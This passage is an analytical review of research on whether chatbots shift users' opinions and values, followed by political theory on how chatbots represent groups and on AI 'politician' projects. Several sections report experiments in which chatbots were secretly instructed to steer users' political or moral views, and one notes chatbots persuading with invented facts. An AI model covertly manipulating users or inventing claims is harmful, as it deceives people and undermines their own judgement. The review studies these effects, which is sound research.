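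Together, the four axes account for only 15 percent of the variation in Claude's values. The rest probably includes some labelling errors and could easily include political differences. For example, an answer in favour of a four-day week and one against it could be equally warm, cautious, detailed and candid, and they would then have the same position on all four axes. The study is therefore a good way to compare the character of different models, but it is of little use for finding out whether Claude leans left or right.

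Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and most towards rigour in English and Russian. In Anthropic's example, feedback on a business plan might sound more favourable to someone who asks in Hindi than to someone who asks in Russian. The labelling could explain part of this difference. If a language routinely uses more polite phrases, Claude may label them as warmth when a native speaker would hardly notice them. Relabelling the same conversations with another company's model, and having native speakers check a sample, would show how much of the difference remains.

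Anthropic does not know why the values Claude expresses vary between languages or how much of this variation is desirable. There may be less training data in some languages, or more professional writing in the data for some than for others. Claude's constitution names values such as warmth and honesty but doesn't specify how they should vary between languages, so the researchers had no standard for judging whether the difference between Claude's responses in Hindi and Russian was a fault.

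## Whether users take on a chatbot's values

To find out whether values pass from a chatbot to its users, researchers have to measure the users, ideally before and after a conversation, and compare them with similar people who had a different conversation or none. The chatbot's answers alone are not enough evidence, because a user who gets a warmer answer in Hindi does not necessarily become a warmer person.

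Experiments of this kind differ in what the chatbot is trying to do. Suppose a user comes away from a chat more favourable to the four-day week. There are three ways this could have happened:

- *Open persuasion*: the chatbot argued for the four-day week, and the user could easily tell.
- *Covert persuasion*: somebody had instructed the chatbot to favour the four-day week, and the user didn't know.
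- *Unintended influence*: nobody gave such an instruction, but the chatbot's training led it to mention tired staff before lost output.

Experiments on open and covert persuasion show what a chatbot can do when instructed to persuade users. Few experiments study unintended influence, and only those show whether chatbots' ordinary leanings spread to their users.

### Open persuasion

Lin and colleagues published the best-known experiments in *Nature* in 2025. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, a conversation of about six minutes moved Americans' support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, considerably more than a video advertisement usually does. Strong partisans moved too, including Trump supporters who came to see Kamala Harris more favourably. The chatbots relied on many factual claims, some of them invented.

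Newer models are better at persuading people than campaign advertisements. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people and found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. The advantage doesn't seem to come mainly from tailoring arguments to the listener. Argyle (2025) found that four kinds of persuasive AI all changed attitudes, but neither customised messages nor a back-and-forth with the AI did much better than a single generic message.

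Lin's team contacted its participants again weeks later. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, conclude from this and similar research that chatbots can change minds "sometimes durably". *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which a chatbot was told to either strengthen or weaken people's views on subjects such as housing and immigration. People became less confident when it argued against their views, an effect that lasted up to 21 days, but no more confident when it argued for them.

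The lock-in hypothesis depends most on users growing surer of a belief each time a chatbot repeats it to them. This experiment does not support that step, since people did not become surer even when a chatbot was actively trying to make them so. They may already have been about as confident as they could be, or one conversation may be too few.

### Opinions suggested in mid-sentence

Research on covert influence began with writing assistants that complete the user's sentences. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with the assistant were twice as likely to write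 a paragraph agreeing with the side it argued for. They were also more likely to hold that opinion in a survey afterwards.

The same research group at Cornell University has since extended this work to subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments with more than 2,500 people in total. When someone began "In my view," the assistant might suggest that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the US Constitution. People who saw such suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a 1-to-5 scale than people who didn't.

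The shift also appeared among people who accepted none of the suggestions, so they were not simply matching their answers to text they had let the assistant write. Reading an argument while forming an opinion may be enough to shift that opinion.

The researchers made these assistants push one side. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about an ordinary assistant, whose suggestions might lean less strongly or in different directions on different subjects.

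### Partisan advice for an imaginary mayor

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied conversations with a chatbot rather than writing assistants. They randomly assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. The two partisan versions had hidden instructions to take a side, including on the experiment's specific topics.

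In one task, participants discussed little-known subjects such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Democrats who used the conservative version of the chatbot moved towards the conservative position, compared with Democrats who used the neutral one, and Republicans who used the liberal version moved towards the liberal position.

In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. They proposed a budget, got the chatbot's feedback and then submitted a final version. These are the average changes for people whose chatbot leaned against their own party, as percentages of the budget:

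| Service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

These are substantial changes for one short conversation. But nearly half the participants had asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget, and people can take advice about an imaginary city without changing their values. Fisher and colleagues measured the effects immediately and did not follow up with participants later.

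The partisan versions used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but differed in what they emphasised. The conservative version talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about a fairer society. This kind of influence is hard to spot in a single answer, as with the slight differences in emphasis between personalised answers about the midterms.

### Users who moved the other way

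People sometimes react to an argument by moving away from its conclusion, which psychologists call a *backfire effect*. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect among people who discussed US defence spending with a chatbot whose values clashed with their own.

The 336 participants rated their preferred level of defence spending from 1 (substantially lower) to 8 (substantially higher), exchanged at least six messages with a chatbot, and then rated it again. One chatbot was instructed to "persuasively convince" the user to cut the military budget, another to convince them to raise it, and a third to stay neutral. Both persuasive chatbots were also instructed to appeal to careful use of public money without naming that principle.

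| Chatbot | Average change in preferred spending |
|---|---|
| For lower spending | −0.44 |
| Neutral | −0.25 |
| For higher spending | +0.18 |

The chatbot favoring higher spending had a clear effect compared with the neutral one. The chatbot favoring lower spending did not, because people who talked to the neutral chatbot also lowered their ratings on average. Wise and colleagues describe this as a test of whether framing an issue in terms of a value is enough to influence people. But the instructions also told the chatbots to persuade, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the framing from the effect of that instruction.

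Judging by their ratings, liberals who talked to the chatbot for higher spending were persuaded more than they were repelled, which weakens the claim that it backfired. Of these 62 liberals, 37 percent raised their rating, compared with 13 percent of liberals who talked to the neutral chatbot. Only 7 (11 percent) lowered their rating, compared with 13 percent after the neutral chatbot. Wise and colleagues count 32 of the 62 as cases of backfire or entrenchment, largely because their written comments opposed higher spending more firmly.

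The evidence from conservatives is slightly better. Of those who talked to the chatbot that favored lower spending, 12 of 35 raised their rating, compared with 9 of 35 who talked to the neutral chatbot, but this difference could easily be chance. One of the 12 took the chatbot's suggestion to move money out of the military as an argument for spending it on stopping illegal immigration. This user had adopted part of the chatbot's reasoning and used it to support a value of their own. Neither an average rating nor a study that only measures whether people end up agreeing with the chatbot would show this.

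### Moral judgements in Hong Kong

An experiment from April 2026 tried to measure something closer to values than spending preferences, which are opinions about policy. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23, for *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Each participant read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, and rated them from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral).

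After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the behaviour and had hidden instructions to shift the rating. It encouraged leniency if the rating was above 5 and strictness if the rating was below 5. In the other four rounds, it discussed a harmless topic, such as whether cats are better than dogs. Participants then rated the behaviour again, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later.

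| | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot encouraged leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot encouraged strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot discussed something else (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The ratings moved in the intended direction and stayed there. Teng and colleagues say the effect strengthened, but the difference between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant.

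The two-week result is hard to interpret because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway. Someone who has 13 seconds to judge the manager and picks 8 may have been slightly harsher than usual, and will probably choose a lower number next time. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. This doesn't show in the last row of the table because high ratings drifting down and low ones drifting up cancel out.

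Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by separating the high and low ratings in the rounds about harmless topics. Neither group changed during the five-minute chat, so regression to the mean doesn't explain the immediate effect. By the two-week follow-up, the high ratings had fallen significantly without any persuasion, while ratings the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted. But because the high ratings fell toward the lowered ones without persuasion, part of the apparent lasting effect would have happened anyway.

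The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of reflection. In the persuasive rounds, people spent five minutes thinking about the behaviour, while in the others they talked about pets. People who discuss a manager's nepotism for five minutes may find reasons to soften a harsh judgement, whichever side the chatbot takes. A round in which the chatbot discussed the same behaviour neutrally would have controlled for this.

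The term "moral values" also overstates what changed. A person can decide that promoting a relative is slightly less bad than they first thought and still care about fairness as much as before. Judgements about how severely to punish the wrongdoer mostly did not change.

### Eight weeks of passing remarks

Velez and colleagues ran the most realistic test of covert persuasion so far. They built their own chatbot, with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After people had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

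- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everybody.
- For 1,106 people, it had no such instructions.
- For 632 people, it also had no such instructions, but they had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

The hidden instructions allowed the chatbot one or two sentences about basic income per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. A user who asked about taxes might read that basic income was one idea for reform and had some merit. The researchers chose the subject because most Americans don't have firm opinions on it and it is relevant to everyday questions about work and money.

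Even so, the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income, and after five weeks it had done so with only a third of the people it was meant to persuade. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, which raised the figure to 60 percent by the end of the study.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
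| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Range of uncertainty for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero on the full three-question scale and indistinguishable from zero on the single question about $1,500 a month. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time. Velez and colleagues note that even a shift of this size could matter in a close election, though they would expect a smaller shift on a subject people feel strongly about.

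Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. When the researchers adjusted for people who never saw an argument for the assigned side, the effect doubled to 0.068 standard deviations, still about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as people whose habits gave it few, but their opinions did not change more.

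The arguments were also much shorter, with about 54 words on basic income in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People also had time to forget them. The effect was 0.099 among those who had given the chatbot an opening within a day of the final survey. This figure is only suggestive, because these people differed from the rest in what they chose to talk about.

The open conversation had an advantage because people answered the questions immediately afterwards. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 21 points would have lasted.

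### Why the two results seem to conflict

Teng and colleagues report that brief chats change people's moral values for weeks, and Velez and colleagues that eight weeks of chats hardly change an opinion. The two experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Teng and colleagues | Velez and colleagues, covert | Velez and colleagues, open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Everyday wrongdoing | Basic income | Basic income |
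| Chatbot's aim | Hidden | Hidden | Easy to see |
| Intensity | Five minutes on each case | A sentence or two in about 3 percent of conversations | One whole conversation |
| Measure | The same case, minutes later and after two weeks | Three policy questions after eight weeks | The same three questions, right after the chat |
| Change, as a share of the scale | 6 percent (leniency), 16 percent (strictness) | 1 percent | 12 percent |

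The changes in the last row are similar in size to the effect of the open conversation and much larger than the effect of the covert remarks. They are not strictly comparable, though, because the changes from Hong Kong are simple before-and-after differences.

The topic probably doesn't explain this. Both teams deliberately chose subjects on which people's opinions could shift, and Teng and colleagues picked behaviour that an earlier group had rated near the middle of the scale. Secrecy probably doesn't explain it either, since the Hong Kong chatbot also hid its aim. The Cornell writing assistants hid theirs too, and they shifted people's opinions by almost half a point on a five-point scale, about as much as the open conversation about basic income.

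The best evidence that intensity makes the difference comes from a smaller test that Velez and colleagues ran on their own platform before the main experiment. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they instructed to be positive about it with some users and balanced with others. The positive version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The test used the same kind of chatbot and much the same group of people as the main experiment, but the covert effect was about five times as large when people had a whole conversation about the subject.

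So both results can be right. A chatbot can change what people say about a subject in a discussion of several minutes, and some of the change can last for weeks. But a chatbot that only makes a remark when the chance arises has little effect, even over two months. We can't tell from the Hong Kong experiment how often people would choose to have such a discussion with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds.

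### Leanings that nobody ordered

In all the experiments on covert persuasion, somebody had told the chatbot which side to take. A few studies looked at what happens without such an instruction.

Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, measured the political positions of 43 models and randomly assigned voters to discuss a policy issue with one. Voters moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards the model's existing position, and the effect was no smaller among people who were familiar with chatbots or interested in politics. The study is the most direct evidence that a model's ordinary leaning can spread to users.

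*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) found that models influenced American voters before the 2024 election, even though the researchers had not designed them to persuade. Biden supporters and neutral voters moved further towards Biden when the model's answers favoured him more strongly. Trump supporters tended to move towards him when the answers favoured him only subtly. This pattern is a correlation, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that voters moved at all. The model may have written more favourable answers for people who were already moving towards Biden.

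Fisher and colleagues found a hint of the same thing by accident. On topics that liberals usually support, such as building more multi-family housing, their neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans to the left. Most participants first asked what the topic was. They may have picked up the model's leaning or just liked the idea once they understood it.

People can also adopt a bias from an AI system that makes no argument. In Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw a biased program's answer. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. But they believed the program had been trained for this task, and the task had a correct answer, so deferring to it was more reasonable than deferring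 to a chatbot about abortion.

In everyday use, a chatbot's ordinary leaning probably has a smaller effect than 3.5 points, because the researchers made sure that people discussed politics, which they rarely do by choice. The open conversation about basic income overstates the effect of covert persuasion for the same reason. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when about 6 percent of Americans' conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues and 0.5 percent concerned elections or voting. Ordinary chatbots also tend to move towards the user's view, so many would not hold their position long enough to change anyone's mind.

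However, a general leaning can affect more conversations than an instruction about one policy. A chatbot that tends to put personal freedom before duty can do so when someone asks about a job, a divorce or an elderly parent, and people take these questions far more seriously than questions about basic income. No experiment has measured whether months of this kind of advice change what users care about.

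Researchers could test this on the platform that Velez and colleagues built. Participants in their study chose between a DeepSeek model and a Claude model, so differences between the two groups would reflect the people more than the models. If researchers instead assigned the models at random, gave them no hidden instructions, and measured users' values before and several months after, any difference between the groups would be the unintended effect of the models.

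### Whether users notice

Many people don't notice when a chatbot is biased, and it may still influence those who do. About three quarters of the people who received slanted suggestions from the Cornell assistants described them as reasonable and balanced. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, 54 percent of those with a partisan chatbot correctly said it was biased. Their opinions changed about as much as everyone else's, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest difference.

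Teng and colleagues' participants found the persuasive chatbot as likeable and convincing as the one that talked about pets, and the researchers conclude from this that participants were unaware of the persuasion. That doesn't follow, because people can like someone they know is trying to win an argument. To test awareness, the researchers would have had to ask participants whether they thought the chatbot had an aim.

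When Velez and colleagues asked, people whose chatbot had hidden instructions were slightly more likely to say that it was biased and trying to persuade them, by about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they had sent about as many messages as everyone else. After the open conversation, people were far more likely to say that the chatbot had tried to persuade them, but it still changed their minds.

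A company that wanted to influence its users would therefore face a trade-off, because longer and more forceful arguments work better but are easier to notice and might drive customers away.

### Whether warnings help

Warnings can make a chatbot less persuasive in an open debate. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued against their political views. Some first read a short warning that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side. The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48 percent, without significantly lowering their trust in AI in general. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue for added no detectable protection.

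Some of this reduction may have occurred because people who had just read about manipulation were reluctant to admit that they had changed their minds. A follow-up a few weeks later, with no reminder of the warning, would help to show whether their views had actually changed less.

The Cornell researchers found that warnings did not stop writing assistants from shifting people's attitudes. "We told people before, and after, to be careful," Mor Naaman, one of the team, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. The results may differ from those for debates because a person in a debate can recognise an argument and answer it, while a suggestion that completes their own sentence can feel like their own thought. This is a guess, since no experiment has compared the two formats using the same warning and the same issues.

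The content of the warning also seems to matter. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policy. Labelling a message as the work of AI or of a human expert did not change how persuasive it was, even though most people believed the label. Such a label identifies the writer but gives no reason to think that the writer is hiding something.

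Warnings about AI mistakes have had some effect outside politics. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified patterns of dark and light cells with help from an AI system that gave bad advice on one type of pattern. People who had read a warning followed this advice nearly as often as those who hadn't, with error rates of 32 and 35 percent on that type. But they repeated the mistake less often in the second phase of the experiment, when their error rate was 15 percent, compared with 24 percent for people who hadn't read the warning and 6 percent for people who had never had the AI's help.

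A warning about bias can also make good arguments less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT talk to 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists about a policy. They instructed it to persuade participants of the economists' view while remaining truthful. ChatGPT was less persuasive when participants had first read that its training data favoured the other party. A politician who dislikes what a chatbot says about tariffs could use the same kind of warning to make it less persuasive, whether or not the chatbot was right.

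## Which groups a chatbot represents and what its users can do

A chatbot that talks a steelworker out of supporting tariffs may agree with most economists and still give the steelworker bad advice. A chatbot could "represent" steelworkers by sharing their opinions or by looking after their interests, and it might do either without the other.

### Standing for a group and acting for it

In a 1967 book, the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished *standing for* people from *acting for* them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* calls the book a common starting point for the subject. A representative can stand for people by resembling them, as a jury does if it has the same mix of ages as its town. Acting for people means promoting their interests, as a lawyer does for clients of any age.

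Suppose most waiters in a town want a four-day week. A chatbot that also favours it resembles them, but it is not acting for those on hourly pay if it never warns them that they would lose wages. A chatbot that opposed the policy might serve them better by telling them to negotiate a higher hourly rate first.

Pitkin argues that representing people requires treating them as capable of judging for themselves and responding to their wishes, not just producing good results for them. A chatbot that quietly steered waiters towards what was best for them would therefore not be representing them, even if it was right about what was best.

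Representatives usually also need *authorisation*, a process that gives them their standing, and *accountability*. The theorist Jane Mansbridge points out that accountability can mean explaining what one has done or facing punishment for it. Commercial chatbots have little authorisation or accountability. Someone who opens a ChatGPT account has asked it to answer questions, not to speak for nurses or Texans. Dissatisfied users can put pressure on the company by leaving, but a group that hardly uses chatbots cannot.

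A chatbot can end up representing a group. The philosopher Wendy Salkin argues that audiences can turn someone into an informal representative, with or without the group's knowledge, by treating what that person says as evidence of what the group wants. This already happens with language models. According to *Speak vs. Know* (2026), a growing number of studies use them in place of human survey respondents. If a researcher asks a model what widows think and believes the answer, the model has become an informal representative of widows, so it matters how closely its answers match the ones they would give.

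### Comparing models with sixty groups

The best-known attempt to measure this, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), tested nine models that are now long out of date. It used 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. For each question, it compared the probabilities that a model gave to the options with the answers of 60 groups, defined by characteristics such as age, religion and income.

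Here is an invented example, in which the question is whether the law should limit the working week to four days:

| | Strongly favour | Favour | Oppose | Strongly oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| People under 30 | 20% | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| People over 65 | 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% |

The comparison asks how far the model's answers would have to move to match the group's. To match people under 30, 50 percent of the model's answers must move from "strongly favour" to "favour" or beyond, 40 percent must cross from "favour" to "oppose", and 10 percent must go on to "strongly oppose". That adds up to 1.0 steps per answer. The formula is

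similarity = 1 − distance / (number of options − 1)

so the model's similarity to people under 30 is 1 − 1.0/3, or 0.67. For people over 65 the distance is 1.4 steps and the similarity is 0.53. Santurkar and colleagues averaged such scores over all the questions.

A model that picked among the four options at random would be only 0.3 steps from either group and would score 0.90 with both. A model may therefore score high because its answers show no clear opinion, rather than because they reflect the group's. This could be why ada, a small early model from OpenAI, scored highest with every income and ideological group.

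Differences between groups are more informative. The table shows some scores for two other OpenAI models. OpenAI had only pretrained davinci, while it had also trained text-davinci-003 on human feedback.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

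Text-davinci-003 resembled every group less than davinci did, and the difference was largest for very conservative people and people on low incomes. It typically gave more than 99 percent probability to a single answer, whereas real groups are divided. For example, its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden 99 percent of the time, which exaggerated even liberals' support for him.

None of the models closely matched the views of people over 65, widowed people, Mormons or frequent churchgoers. The people who rated the models' answers could be part of the reason. OpenAI had reported that its raters for an earlier project were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were over 65. Santurkar and colleagues warn that this doesn't establish the cause, because OpenAI has not published who rated answers for its commercial models.

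When Santurkar and colleagues asked the models to answer as a member of a particular group, most came a little closer to that group's opinions, but they still matched some groups better than others. *Speak vs. Know* likewise concludes from more recent studies that instructions and examples narrow the gaps without closing them.

Newer evidence on default answers is mostly about political parties. For example, Törnberg and Schimmel found that recent models lean towards Democrats, but we can learn little from this about whether the models' answers still match those of widows or Mormons poorly.

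A model can also underrepresent a group without having any political leaning. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had several models summarise 1,000 Americans' opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes life. Every model's summaries represented participants who said they thought their view was a minority one less well than everybody else. The researchers think that on tariffs the models overlooked opinions that came up rarely.

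### Chatbots built to represent people

A few projects have set out to build a chatbot that represents people. Victoria University of Wellington, a technology company and the entrepreneur Nick Gerritsen created SAM, which launched in New Zealand in 2017. SAM described itself as considering "everyone's position, without bias". According to the university's *Meet the world’s first virtual politician* (2017), it received more than 2,000 Facebook messages a day, and its website ran a survey with more specific questions. Springload, which gave the project technical advice, says SAM also collected news, blogs and forum posts. Language-processing software was supposed to turn all this into the opinion of the average citizen.

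The average view is a poor guide where people disagree, because it may be one that nobody holds. The people who messaged SAM chose to do so, and nothing suggests that they were representative of New Zealanders. SAM never ran for office, so voters had no chance to accept or reject it.

In *Democracy’s New Best Friend*, a July 2024 press release on Scoop, Gerritsen's group says that SAM's successor, Parker, draws attention to peer-reviewed research and gives priority to the common good. Political theorists would say that SAM was meant to be a *delegate*, who follows people's stated wishes, and that Parker is closer to a *trustee*, who judges what is best for them. Voters can remove a real politician, but Parker's developers do the tuning that Gerritsen refers to when he says, "You can't tune a real politician like this!"

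Denmark's Synthetic Party, founded in 2022 by an artists' collective and a non-profit organisation, wanted to represent the roughly 20 percent of Danes who don't vote. Its chatbot, Leader Lars, learned from the programmes of Danish fringe parties since 1970. Vice's *This Danish Political Party Is Led by an AI* explains that the founders also saved the bot's conversations with people anywhere in the world to train it further. The resulting policies included a basic income of 100,000 kroner a month, more than double the average Danish salary. Some policies contradicted each other, which co-founder Asker Staunæs thought could be interesting. Human candidates were to interpret the bot's output.

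Fringe parties are an odd source for non-voters' opinions, because people who found parties care a great deal about elections, while non-voters may stay at home out of boredom, contentment or despair. Leader Lars's party had 11 of the 20,000 signatures it needed for the election that November. Fortune (2022) and Vice both reported its aim of embodying non-voters' values. On Salkin's account, readers who believed that it did so would have made Leader Lars a spokesman for people who had never heard of it. The project has since moved largely into art. Aarhus University's *Asker Bryld Staunæs* describes exhibitions where AI parties from several countries meet, and plans for a new party in the 2027 mayoral election in Linz, Austria.

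AI Steve came closest to real representation, because people could vote for it. It stood for the British Parliament in Brighton Pavilion in July 2024 as the avatar of entrepreneur Steve Endacott, who also ran the company behind the campaign's technology (Smith, 2024, *Britain’s first AI politician claims he will bring trust back to politics*). Residents could discuss policies with the bot, and volunteers called validators rated each proposal from one to ten. Only proposals with more than 50 percent support would become policy (Euronews, 2024). Endacott had written many of the first proposals, according to the candidate's statement in Who Can I Vote For?'s *AI Steve*, and promised to vote in Parliament as constituents directed in their feedback.

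The validators were volunteers, so their majority view could easily have differed from the majority view in Brighton. UK Parliament's *Election for the constituency of Brighton Pavilion on 4 July 2024* records 179 votes for AI Steve out of 52,363, the fewest of eight candidates, but most voters were probably judging the idea of an AI candidate rather than the policies.

Companies that make openly partisan chatbots don't consult their users about the chatbots' political positions, and don't need to. They can write positions into the system prompt, as xAI did with some of Grok's, and see which users stay. One partisan chatbot, Arya, belongs to Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, and was still in use in 2026. *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* (Vivek, 2026) reports that Arya and five better-known chatbots handled political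 questions very differently. If Gab's users like Arya's answers, that shows that the answers resemble their views, but not that the users had any say in the answers or benefit from them.

### How much each group should count

Pooling feedback from all users kept the models in Törnberg and colleagues' experiment from drifting apart. But even a company that wanted to represent everybody would have to choose how much each group's feedback counts.

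Suppose a bakery is moving to a four-day week, and 95 percent of its employees would quite like Monday off, while 5 percent need Saturday off for religious reasons. A model that learns from their ratings will tend to recommend Monday if every rating counts equally. Giving the two groups equal weight instead would give each member of the smaller group 19 times as much influence as each member of the larger. A thumbs-up doesn't record that Saturday matters far more to one group than Monday does to the other. Letting employees choose their own day could satisfy both groups, but the model learns to recommend this only if somebody suggests it and the raters like it.

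Pollsters routinely give more weight to the answers of people who are underrepresented in their sample, and a company could do the same with older users' ratings. This would make the ratings resemble the population's, but the company would still have to decide when not to follow the majority.

The size of a group doesn't settle whether it should get extra weight either. To most people, it seems fair to give extra weight to the bakery's religious minority but not to the 5 percent who think women shouldn't work there, although the two groups are the same size. Melissa Williams, a political theorist, would guarantee a voice to groups with a history of exclusion. This principle is reasonable, but it wouldn't obviously help people over 65, whom the old models matched so badly, because they already have plenty of political power.

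Companies already make such decisions. OpenAI, for example, exempted fundamental human rights from its neutrality rule without a vote by users. Letting users vote wouldn't solve the problem, because the majority would then decide when minorities need protection from it.

### One chatbot, several, or one for each person

One solution is a single even-handed chatbot for everybody. People who disagree could then argue about the same answer, and any slant a researcher found would be one that affects every user. Edmund Burke defended a similar idea in 1774, when he described Parliament as an assembly of "one nation, with one interest". But a shared chatbot also spreads its mistakes to everyone at once, and even-handedness between two parties can leave out people neither party represents.

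People who prefer several openly partisan chatbots can cite Nadia Urbinati, who thinks a representative's main job is to disagree on constituents' behalf. A user who knows a chatbot is conservative can discount what it says, or go to it for the best case against a four-day week. But this works only if people also consult the other side's chatbot, and the participants in Heseltine and colleagues' experiment mostly returned to a model they had already preferred. Acemoglu and colleagues found that several smaller systems improve learning, but those systems specialised in topics rather than parties, so the finding gives little support to having partisan chatbots.

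The third option, adapting to each user, seems to best fit Pitkin's idea of acting for someone, because people's interests differ. The usual objection is sycophancy. Another follows from the argument, made by theorists such as Michael Saward, that representatives partly create the wishes they claim to represent. If a chatbot keeps telling a user that they value freedom over security, they may eventually come to do so.

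Much of this conflict goes away if a chatbot adapts to people's circumstances and not to their opinions. It should tell a waiter on hourly pay about the lost wages and the restaurant's owner about staffing, whatever they think of the four-day week. Both should get the same account of the arguments for and against a law, and either should be able to ask for a one-sided version. Somebody would still have to decide how to weigh different groups when writing the shared account. It may also be hard to adapt only to circumstances, because a model may infer people's opinions from their circumstances.

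### What a user can check

According to Anthropic's figures, politics comes up in about 6 percent of Americans' conversations with Claude. The share of users who bring it up could be much higher. If political conversations were spread evenly, 71 percent of users would have at least one political conversation in every 20. That share would be far lower if a few users had most of the political conversations.

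Looking for information is the main use of generative AI in France, according to Badouard's *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter* ("AI, tell me who to vote for") (2026). Badouard wonders how many people will ask a chatbot on 18 April 2027, the day of the presidential election's first round, to choose a candidate for them based on their past conversations.

Users can check whether a chatbot is tailoring its answers to them by asking the same question with memory on and with it off, at least twice each way, as the Princeton researchers did in their audit of ChatGPT. This can expose obvious tailoring, such as a reply about taxes that brings up the user's divorce, but not a shift as slight as the one the audit found. If one user's answers vary as much as those in the audit did, reliably detecting a shift that small would take about 1,600 answers with memory on and another 1,600 with it off. Reading the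 list of saved memories is quicker and shows some of the information the chatbot can draw on.

Comparing two chatbots is more useful for finding what an answer leaves out. If a user asks both about the four-day week and Claude mentions lost wages but Grok doesn't, the user learns about a possible drawback and sees that Grok omitted it. Agreement between them is weaker evidence, because chatbots are trained on much of the same text and often share a stance, as the models in IssueBench did.

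The wording of a question also affects the answer. To see a chatbot's default answer, users can leave out their own opinion and avoid one side's vocabulary. They can then ask for the best case against that answer, or ask who would lose money if everyone followed it. The question about money addresses interests, which a balanced list of opinions may not cover.

Published system prompts let anyone see whether a company has told its chatbot to distrust the media or avoid a subject, and they made the New York Times' test of Grok possible. They don't reveal what the model learned in training, how much users' ratings counted, or what the chatbot has retrieved or remembered about the user. A published prompt may also be out of date, and users can't check that it is the one in use. Because prompts seldom include the reasons for their instructions, the company has given only part of an account, in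 Mansbridge's terms.

### Twenty people and their value profiles

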